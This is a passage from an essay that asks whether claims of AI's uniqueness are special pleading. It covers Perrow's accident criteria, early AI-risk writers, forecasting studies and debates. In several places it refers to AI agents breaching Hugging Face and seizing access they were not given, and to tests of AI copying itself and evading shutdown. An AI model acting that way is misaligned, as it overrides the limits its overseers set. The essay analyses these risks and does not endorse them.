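As an illustration, suppose we describe AI and 20 other technologies by yes-or-no properties and decide every answer by coin flip, so the properties mean nothing. With five properties, the chance that a given technology matches AI on all five is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that none of the 20 matches AI on all five is (31/32)²⁰, or about 53%. With ten properties, the chance that none matches on all ten is (1023/1024)²⁰, or about 98%.

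The same is true of every other technology in the set. If a writer who disliked bicycles flipped ten coins for each technology, the bicycle's results would differ from those of every other technology 98% of the time, and the writer could then report that the bicycle was unique.

Someone who can choose the properties needs even fewer of them. Suppose an advocate knows of 15 properties that AI has, and that every other technology has each of them with a probability of one half. Any particular three of the 15 have only about a 7% chance of excluding all 20 technologies. But there are 455 ways to choose three, and on average about 31 of them will exclude all 20. Researchers can make the same mistake. One study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It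 found several high correlations, but it had examined so many pairs that some high correlations were likely to occur by chance.

Unlike coin flips, real properties tend to come in clusters. Anything that is software, for example, is also easy to copy and transport. It therefore takes a longer list of properties to make AI unique, but uniqueness still isn't evidence of danger. Each property needs its own link to harm, and one way to look for that link is to imagine AI without the property. If a dangerous system could not copy itself, people could stop it by switching off one machine, so copying belongs on the list. Having written a sonnet can be left off, because the system would be just as dangerous if it never had.

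Some things are dangerous only in combination. Fuel, oxygen and heat can burn down a house, but none of them can start a fire without the other two, and chemists can explain why. An advocate who says that only AI combines certain properties needs a similar explanation of why the combination matters. There is one for goals of its own and superhuman ability, since neither a hostile system that always lost nor an all-powerful one with no reason to hurt anybody would do much damage. The advocate can't assume that every other pair of properties on the list works this way.

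The comparisons with companies and with our descendants led to further requirements, among them that the system be able to continue without human cooperation. A critic may see these as fudging. The philosopher John Worrall's account of astronomy helps to answer this objection. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add small circles, called epicycles, to explain this, whereas Copernicus needed no addition, because an Earth that orbits the Sun will regularly pass other planets. The requirement of independence is more like Copernicus's explanation. It follows from the idea that a thing is most dangerous when nobody can stop it, and it would have followed even if nobody had made the comparison with companies. A requirement that the system run on silicon would be like an epicycle, because it doesn't follow from that idea.

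### Can the premise ever lose?

The blog post *But AI is Different* argues that advocates defend their premise in a way that no evidence could defeat, which is a worse fault than having a convenient list. It gives three examples. People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, which suggests that they could control AI, but advocates reply that slaves had human goals and limited power. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly optimise anything, but advocates reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. Current AI systems don't recursively improve themselves, because progress depends on building more computing capacity, but advocates reply that a system more capable than us would get around limits that look binding to us.

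The post describes three moves behind these replies. "Reference-class escape" puts superintelligence outside every sample of past cases. "Capability-as-universal-solvent" assumes that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle. "Disanalogy on demand" leaves the future system so vague that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way suits the argument. Sceptics' evidence then has no effect, which, according to the post, explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. Karl Popper made much the same complaint about Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis, whose supporters, he said, could adjust them to explain anything that happened.

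But the three replies are not equally bad. The reply about slaves relies on specific differences that bear directly on control, and historians can confirm them without having an opinion about AI. The reply about self-improvement deserves the criticism. Saying that a clever system will find a way around a shortage of chips doesn't explain how, or answer Naam's point that somebody still has to build the factory. An advocate who says instead that better algorithms could get more out of existing chips has given a specific method, and researchers can measure how quickly such gains arrive.

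It is sometimes reasonable to rescue a theory with a late addition. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle was carrying away the energy that seemed to vanish in a form of radioactive decay. The proposal looked like a patch, and Pauli doubted that anyone would ever detect the particle, but experimenters detected it, the neutrino, in 1956. Popper objected to additions that nobody can test independently, and the neutrino turned out to be testable.

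A calculation shows how evidence could count against a premise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an advocate in 2025 thinks there is a 30% probability that advanced AI agents will tend to seize access they were not given. He puts the probability of an incident like the Hugging Face breach within two years at 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. After the breach, his probability for the claim should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If two years had passed without such an incident, it should have fallen to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.56), or about 10%. Someone who would have stayed at 30% after two quiet years is not justified in moving to 63% after the breach. For the same reason, anyone who counts the breach as evidence must also give some weight to the research agents that gave up attractive claims and made no serious attempt to cheat.

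The post also argues that philosophical forecasts have a bad record. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, which argued fiercely about "the working class" and "the people" but overlooked dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange, which matter far more to economic development. The post adds that historians, even with full archives, still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should do worse. The comparison is a little loose, because a doctor may correctly predict a heart attack without being able to say how much of it was due to smoking and how much to diet.

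One reader replied that history cannot settle some questions about AI. He considered it a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. But he thought it dubious to conclude that AI won't take over all mental work because electricity and television didn't, since AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing so. He also saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for judging how likely people are to lose control of their future. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a base rate for an unprecedented event. It does not make the conceptual reasoning reliable, and he admitted that no approach to these questions is especially good.

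Another reply came from a commenter called Luci, who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with a stake in the answer. Luci argued that if we understand unprecedented systems so poorly, putting AI in the same class as past technology panics is as arbitrary as taking it out. That is correct, and it counts against confident sceptics as much as confident advocates. Luci added that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when one possible error is so much worse than the other. How much caution it justifies depends on how burdensome the precautions are and whether the bad outcome has more than a negligible probability, and we can't determine either from ignorance alone.

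### Criteria written for other hazards

An advocate can avoid much of the suspicion by borrowing criteria that someone developed for other technologies. Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that Perrow left both AI and software off his chart of technologies, so he can't have chosen his criteria to fit them.

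Perrow's first criterion is complex interactions. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators often can't see. His second is tight coupling. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so trouble in one part spreads to another before anyone can intervene. Systems with both properties are prone to what he called normal accidents. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that "normal" means built into the way the system works, not frequent.

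At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments misled them into thinking the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Together, these small faults melted part of the core.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart. They judged it complex because nobody can directly interpret how a large neural network reaches its output. They considered its coupling loose because few systems at the time passed one model's output to another, but they expected it to tighten.

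| Technology | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Most manufacturing | Mostly simple | Loose |
| Rail transport | Mostly simple | Tight |
| Universities | Complex | Loose |
| Nuclear plants | Complex | Tight |
| AI in 2023, according to Bianchi and colleagues | Complex | Loose |
| Future AI, according to Bianchi and colleagues | Complex | Tight |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit the forecast quite well. Their message board connected agents that were supposed to be separate, and it grew faster than OpenAI reacted. But the agents depended on runs that OpenAI could end, and the trouble did not spread through the rest of the internet, so they were only loosely coupled to most of the world.

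A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read and sign is loosely coupled too, because the reader can catch its mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues recommend this kind of slack for a car that takes spoken orders, which could ask the driver to confirm before it acted. Whether AI meets Perrow's criteria therefore depends on how people use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular use of AI has to describe the relevant interactions. Perrow's criteria give less support to the claim that AI as such is dangerous than to an objection to swarms of unsupervised agents.

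Bianchi and colleagues add two criteria to Perrow's. One is availability, because anyone can obtain AI models but few people can obtain a reactor. The other is incompleteness, because AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both are plausibly linked to harm, but Bianchi and colleagues chose them with AI in mind, so only Perrow's original pair has the advantage of having been chosen independently.

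People can fudge even the original pair when they apply it. Reason's article puts AI beside nuclear plants and space missions before AI's coupling has tightened. The experts also disagree about Chernobyl. Bianchi and colleagues write that the disaster unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. But according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself concluded in his 1999 edition that it was not a normal accident, because serious management failures had caused it and the technology had not made it inevitable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a management problem at Three Mile Island as well, where staff had improvised around minor faults for years, until the improvisations became standard practice. If a critic can reclassify almost any accident as bad management, Perrow's theory could become as hard to refute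 as the premise that AI is different.

Some organisations also seem to be exceptions to his prediction. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) reviews research on nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid, whose operators run complex and dangerous systems with few catastrophes. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. Dietterich concludes that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as an organisation of this kind. OpenAI did not work this way in the summer of 2026, when one team's knowledge about the message board never reached the leaders who needed it.

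Perrow's criteria put risky uses of AI in the same group as nuclear plants, so they support caution without making AI unique. Perrow also drew a conclusion from them that many advocates will dislike. He sorted dangerous technologies into those that societies should redesign and those that they should abandon, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power. Bianchi and colleagues describe this choice but say that abandoning AI "is not an option", since people's hopes for a better future usually rely on it. Electricity companies could have said the same about reactors in 1984. Ruling out abandonment for this reason makes an exception in AI's favour, which needs to be justified by a relevant difference as much as an exception against AI does.

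An advocate who supports nuclear power can use Perrow's criteria, complexity and coupling, while rejecting his verdict on reactors. But these criteria won't show that AI deserves stricter treatment, because they indicate how prone a system is to accidents, not how bad the worst accident would be.

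## When were the criteria stated, and have they changed?

Perrow chose his criteria with reactors and chemical plants in mind. Advocates took most of theirs from people who were already thinking about intelligent machines, so their criteria are less independent of AI than his. But those people published long before anyone had a system to fit the criteria to, and some of them judged other technologies at the same time.

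### From Wiener to Bostrom

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal Science that people who give a task to a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. One of his examples was the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, was more hopeful. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be the last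 invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good stated two of the criteria, superhuman ability and self-improvement, while arguing for building the machine. He later changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which the journalist James Barrat published after Good's death, he suspected that the word "survival" in his earlier argument should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

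Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. His essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it people would only get more new technology than they could absorb. He expected events to outpace human understanding, and doubted that laws could prevent this, because anyone who obeyed them would lose to someone who didn't.

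Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired in 2000. His main criterion was self-replication. He argued that one self-copying thing can become many, whereas a bomb blows up only once. He applied this criterion to robots, genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology (tiny machines that could assemble things atom by atom). He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in all three fields. An advocate who treats copying as a danger only in AI has to explain why Joy was wrong about genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

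Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" (2002) defines its category before listing what belongs in it. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom argued that trial and error is useless against such risks because nobody could learn from the error. He then ranked the possible sudden disasters, roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

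The idea that developers train AI systems without designing them in detail became important later, as did the practice. Yudkowsky touched on it in 2008 with the story of a neural network that the American army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The army had photographed its tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. (The story is probably a legend.)

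| Criterion | Early statement | What the writer applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Own goals | Wiener, 1960 | Machines that learn |
| Beyond human ability | Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machines |
| Self-improvement | Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machines |
| Pace | Vinge, 1993 | Any superhuman intelligence, including enhanced human brains |
| Copying | Joy, 2000 | Robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology |
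| No second attempt | Bostrom, 2002 | Every existential risk |
| Trained, not designed | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Neural networks |

Six of the seven criteria were in print by 2002, ten years before the neural networks that started the present boom, so nobody chose those six to fit a chatbot. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who searches decades of speculation for a familiar idea will usually find it. The last column is harder to dismiss this way, because Joy and Bostrom in particular used criteria that counted against several technologies, and Bostrom did not rank AI first.

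### People who changed sides

Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence before he came to fear it, whereas critics who raise the after-the-fact objection suppose that the fear came first. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he recalled growing up among technology enthusiasts and wanting superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that anything so intelligent would work out what was right and do it. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build it. He began to consider what to do if his assumption was wrong, at first only as a precaution. Eventually he decided that it was wrong, and then realised that his own project might have killed everyone.

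Bostrom, later one of the best-known advocates of caution about AI, also once saw a reason to hurry its development. In a 2003 paper he recommended, with reservations, developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people survive nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to protect them from superintelligence.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later changed his mind. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute persuaded him that he had misjudged the risk from AI. He also concluded that no established academic field had the relevant expertise. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already warned publicly about the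 risk.

Karnofsky changed his mind, so it is hard to accuse him of defending what he always believed. But people can rationalise a new belief as easily as an old one. His organisation also consulted a poor sample, because people who have publicly warned about a danger will mostly say that it is real.

### Equal odds for nanotechnology

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophes. A book published that month, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, discusses advanced nanotechnology and general AI alongside nuclear war and global warming. EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* quotes Bostrom giving advanced nanotechnology as an example of a danger from future technologies. The headline of Reason's dispatch from the conference, *The End of Humanity*, listed "Nukes, Nanotech, or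 God-Like Artificial Intelligences".

In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the median participant gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI each a 5% chance of causing human extinction before 2100. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published his own risk estimates for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020).

| Hazard | Bostrom's ranking, 2002 | Survey median for extinction by 2100, 2008 | Ord's estimate for the next century, 2020 |
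|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1st | 5% | No separate figure |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Superintelligent AI | 4th | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 5th | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nanotechnology accident | 6th | 0.5% | No separate figure |
| Natural pandemic | 9th | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |

The columns measure different things. Ord counted any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, not just extinction, and his figures are one man's judgement. The survey was informal, and its respondents were attending a conference on catastrophes, so they presumably worried about them more than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some of those might have meant zero, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

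The survey also asked about smaller disasters, and AI stands out in those answers. The median chance that AI would kill at least a million people was 10%, at least a billion 5%, and everyone 5%. For nanotechnology weapons the figures were 25%, 10% and 5%, and for an engineered pandemic 30%, 10% and 2%. These figures suggest that participants in 2008 thought AI less likely than nanotechnology weapons to kill a million people, but expected any AI that killed a billion to kill everyone. This is only a rough reading, because the medians may come from different people. On this reading, participants already believed that AI would allow no second attempt, though they didn't think it was the most likely disaster.

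Twelve years later Ord put AI well ahead of everything else. He mentions nanotechnology but gives it no separate estimate, grouping it with other man-made risks that he puts at 1 in 50 altogether. Concern about nanotechnology declined mainly because nobody built the self-replicating assemblers that Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The chemist Richard Smalley argued that they could not work, and "nanotechnology" came to mean things like coatings and very fine powders.

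Advocates can cite this as a sign of good faith. They warned about nanotechnology because it met their criterion, then ranked it lower when the danger did not get closer. People who were only looking for reasons to fear AI would have no need to rank another technology alongside it.

But it also counts against their method. In 2008 they judged both technologies mainly by reasoning about machines that did not exist, and gave both the same odds. One has since stalled. The estimates run until 2100, so nobody has refuted them, but eighteen years with little progress towards an assembler should make anyone less confident in forecasts produced this way. AI's progress since then is a better reason to worry about AI than any estimate from 2008.

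Some fear of nanotechnology also remains. In many later stories of an AI takeover, the AI designs self-replicating assemblers and uses them as weapons. If assemblers are impossible, the AI in those stories would have to use a different weapon.

### Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked on AI risk himself. In a 2018 talk, and at greater length in a 2020 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he examined the arguments that had persuaded many of his colleagues, chiefly those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. He found them weaker than one would expect given their influence.

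Many of these arguments assume a sudden jump, in which a system goes from unimpressive to overwhelming before anyone can react. Hanson had long doubted this. Garfinkel pointed out how much else depends on that assumption. If AI improves gradually, people will first meet weaker systems with the same faults, and can study and correct those faults while the stakes are low.

He also thought the classic arguments separate a machine's abilities too sharply from its goals. They describe somebody giving a badly worded goal to a machine that is already a brilliant planner. In machine learning, developers shape both at once. A household robot that vacuums up the hamster is a bad cleaner rather than a brilliant one with the wrong goal, and its makers will keep training it before they sell it.

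His third complaint, about instrumental convergence, was that even if most possible goals would lead a powerful system to harm people, it doesn't follow that the goals engineers actually produce would. Most ways of assembling an aeroplane's parts produce something that can't fly, but a passenger can infer almost nothing from this about the aeroplane at the gate.

Garfinkel thought AI risk deserved more work, partly because so few people had examined its central arguments closely, but he did not conclude that AI was safe. His criticism is strongest against the argument that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. It is less conclusive about AI systems' goals, because training rewards a system for what developers can observe, and a system can learn to do well by that measure for reasons they did not intend.

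### Discoveries or rescues?

By the time of that interview, some advocates had already moved to other arguments. In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), the researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe without a sudden jump. In his scenario, people gradually hand over decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, until nobody understands the result well enough to change course. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe: more destructive warfare or military escalation, faster progress in other dangerous sciences, and loss of control over a superhuman system. Only the third requires an AI with goals of its own.

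The emphasis on opaque training looks like a discovery, because developers changed how they build AI and an argument about where its goals come from had to change too. People with no opinion about extinction can also confirm the opacity. Doctors, for example, complain that they can't tell how a diagnostic program reached its result. Competition between developers was not a new criterion, because Vinge had relied on it in 1993.

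Concern about misuse was not new either, since Joy had worried in 2000 about small groups with the knowledge to cause mass destruction. Making misuse the central concern makes the overall danger easier to believe, but it weakens the case for treating AI as an exception, because people misuse other technologies too.

The literal-minded genie is a more awkward case, because language models interpret ordinary requests quite well, and readers of the early stories would not have expected that. Advocates answer that they never doubted the machine would understand, only that it would care. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made this argument in 2014, before language models could interpret requests this well, so it was not invented in response. In its example, an AI told to make people happy might understand perfectly well that its programmers did not mean electrodes in the brain and implant them anyway,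 because its goal was never to do what they meant. Many popular versions of the story left this argument out.

A better test for a rescue is whether an advocate's estimate falls when he gives up an argument. Suppose he once thought a sudden jump 60% likely, and put the chance of catastrophe at 30% with a jump and 10% without one, for a total of 22%. If he now thinks a jump only 20% likely, his total should fall to 14%. To keep it at 22% without changing the 30% figure, he would have to double the risk he assigns to gradual progress, from 10% to 20%, and he would need new evidence for that. Few advocates have published their estimates in enough detail for anyone to check.

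### The critics' grounds have moved too

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of experts to consider whether people might lose control of computer-based intelligence. The panel, as quoted by Yampolskiy, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy's 2021 list of sceptics' objections began with three about time: superintelligence is too far off, it will arrive slowly enough for people to prepare, and there is no obvious path to it from current AI.

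In 2023, when governments were discussing AI risk, critics often objected that it lacked evidence or distracted from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article that called it "a purely hypothetical risk", and a Nature editorial that said people should stop talking about a future doomsday when AI was already doing harm.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument that AI's effects will be slow applies even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit. The argument therefore doesn't depend on when better AI arrives. Someone who was calm in 2009 because they thought capable AI was remote, and is calm now because they expect its effects to be slow, has reached the same conclusion for a different reason.

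Most of this change, though, comes from different sceptics speaking at different times, and no sceptic has to answer for another's argument. The fair test is to follow one person. Pinker relied on slow progress in 2015, and by 2022 language models had refuted some of his intuitions, yet his view of the danger hardly changed. His other arguments may be enough to support that view, but he should explain why it hardly changed, just as an advocate who abandons the sudden jump should explain why they still put the risk at 22%.

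Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses a criterion that shifts over time. They define artificial general intelligence as a system that can do every economically valuable task, and they expect it to keep receding, because automation makes a task cheap and people then turn to tasks that machines can't yet do. This is sound economics. Copying manuscripts was once valuable work, but we no longer judge machines by whether they can do it. But it also means that AI could do everything people were paid to do in 2025 and still fall short of the definition. To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and they have since agreed with their opponents on what would make their framework no longer useful.

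### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics to find out what would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and most of the concerned participants were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, and a version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

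Over eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum, and met an opponent by video every two weeks. At these meetings, each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Together with the researchers, the participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate, and then forecast the most promising ones.

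The underlying question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. From start to end, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public beginning to take AI seriously that spring, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

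Each side could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of each other's views doesn't explain the gap. The table gives median answers for some of the events they considered.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
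| AI kills people in two incidents, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

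Sceptics would respond mainly to demonstrations. If METR found that AI could survive by itself, the median sceptic's estimate would rise about tenfold, though only to 1%. Concerned participants already half expected such a finding, so it would hardly change their estimates, but they would be slightly reassured if there were none by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether METR had made the finding by then would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The breach of Hugging Face does not settle the question, because the reports describe no agent that planned to survive the test.

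Sceptics could not consistently have expected their estimates to move much, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates he might hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If someone at 0.1% thought he had a 20% chance of ending up at 1%, his present estimate would be too low, since that chance alone implies at least 0.2%.

Some of the figures are also unstable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to estimate the risk if AI caused escalating deaths, they put it at 37%. They put it at 17% when they had about an hour for a similar question. Perhaps with more time they considered that such deaths would frighten governments into acting.

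For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be sensible, since a superforecaster who hears that other superforecasters have become alarmed may infer that they learned something. But it gives outsiders only a change of opinion to look for.

The sceptics also treated AI as more than just another technology. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% among the concerned participants. They gave a 30% chance to a group of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned participants gave 40%. The two groups differed most about timing. The concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main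 force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Concerned participants were also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* raised the charge of special pleading here. The reader wrote that if participants trust such arguments on every subject, they may be right or wrong but are not necessarily biased, whereas if they trust them only about AI, they may be protecting an idea they are attached to. The study did not test whether their trust extended to other subjects. The 2008 Oxford survey provides partial evidence that it does, because a similar group of people also accepted a long theoretical argument about nanotechnology.

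Another reader replied that the difference may come from the positions rather than the people. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will occur. That explains why advocates rely on theory, but it doesn't make the theory more reliable. The superforecasters' reliance on history has also led to errors. In a 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

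### A critic at zero

In the months after the breach of Hugging Face, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind) was questioned by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Prakash accepts much of what earlier sceptics denied. He expects AI to begin recursively improving itself within a year, and says it may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", for economic reasons. He argues that many AIs and people will compete, that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that building them takes time.

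Shapira asked Prakash whether he could imagine an incident, far more shocking than that breach, which would make him take doom seriously. Prakash replied that he already expected much crazier things to happen but still completely ruled out the death of all humans.

If his theory predicts strange events, he is reasonable not to be alarmed by them. But no event can change a probability of exactly zero, because under Bayes' rule new evidence multiplies the odds a person starts with, and any multiple of zero is zero. The sceptics who said 0.12% could still raise their estimate in response to evidence.

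Earlier in the conversation Prakash had given a better answer, "probably 0%" and perhaps 5% at the high end. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends reporting ignorance in a similar way. If one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and giving both numbers is more honest than choosing one.

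Prakash also complained about shifting arguments. Shapira described self-replicating nanomachines, then said that in practice they would probably look biological, like a colony of bacteria growing in the shape of buildings. Prakash remarked that they had moved from nanomachines to bacteria. The change makes the scenario easier to defend, since bacteria exist and copy themselves, whereas nobody has built such a nanomachine. But it doesn't explain how an AI would get bacteria to grow into buildings, so Prakash was right to ask for something concrete.

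The same demand applies to him, and his own argument suggests how he could meet it. He is calm because people must pay for data centres and build them. That reason would no longer hold if AI systems earned their own money, ordered their own chips and built their own data centres without anyone's approval. He could say now what his estimate would be in that case.
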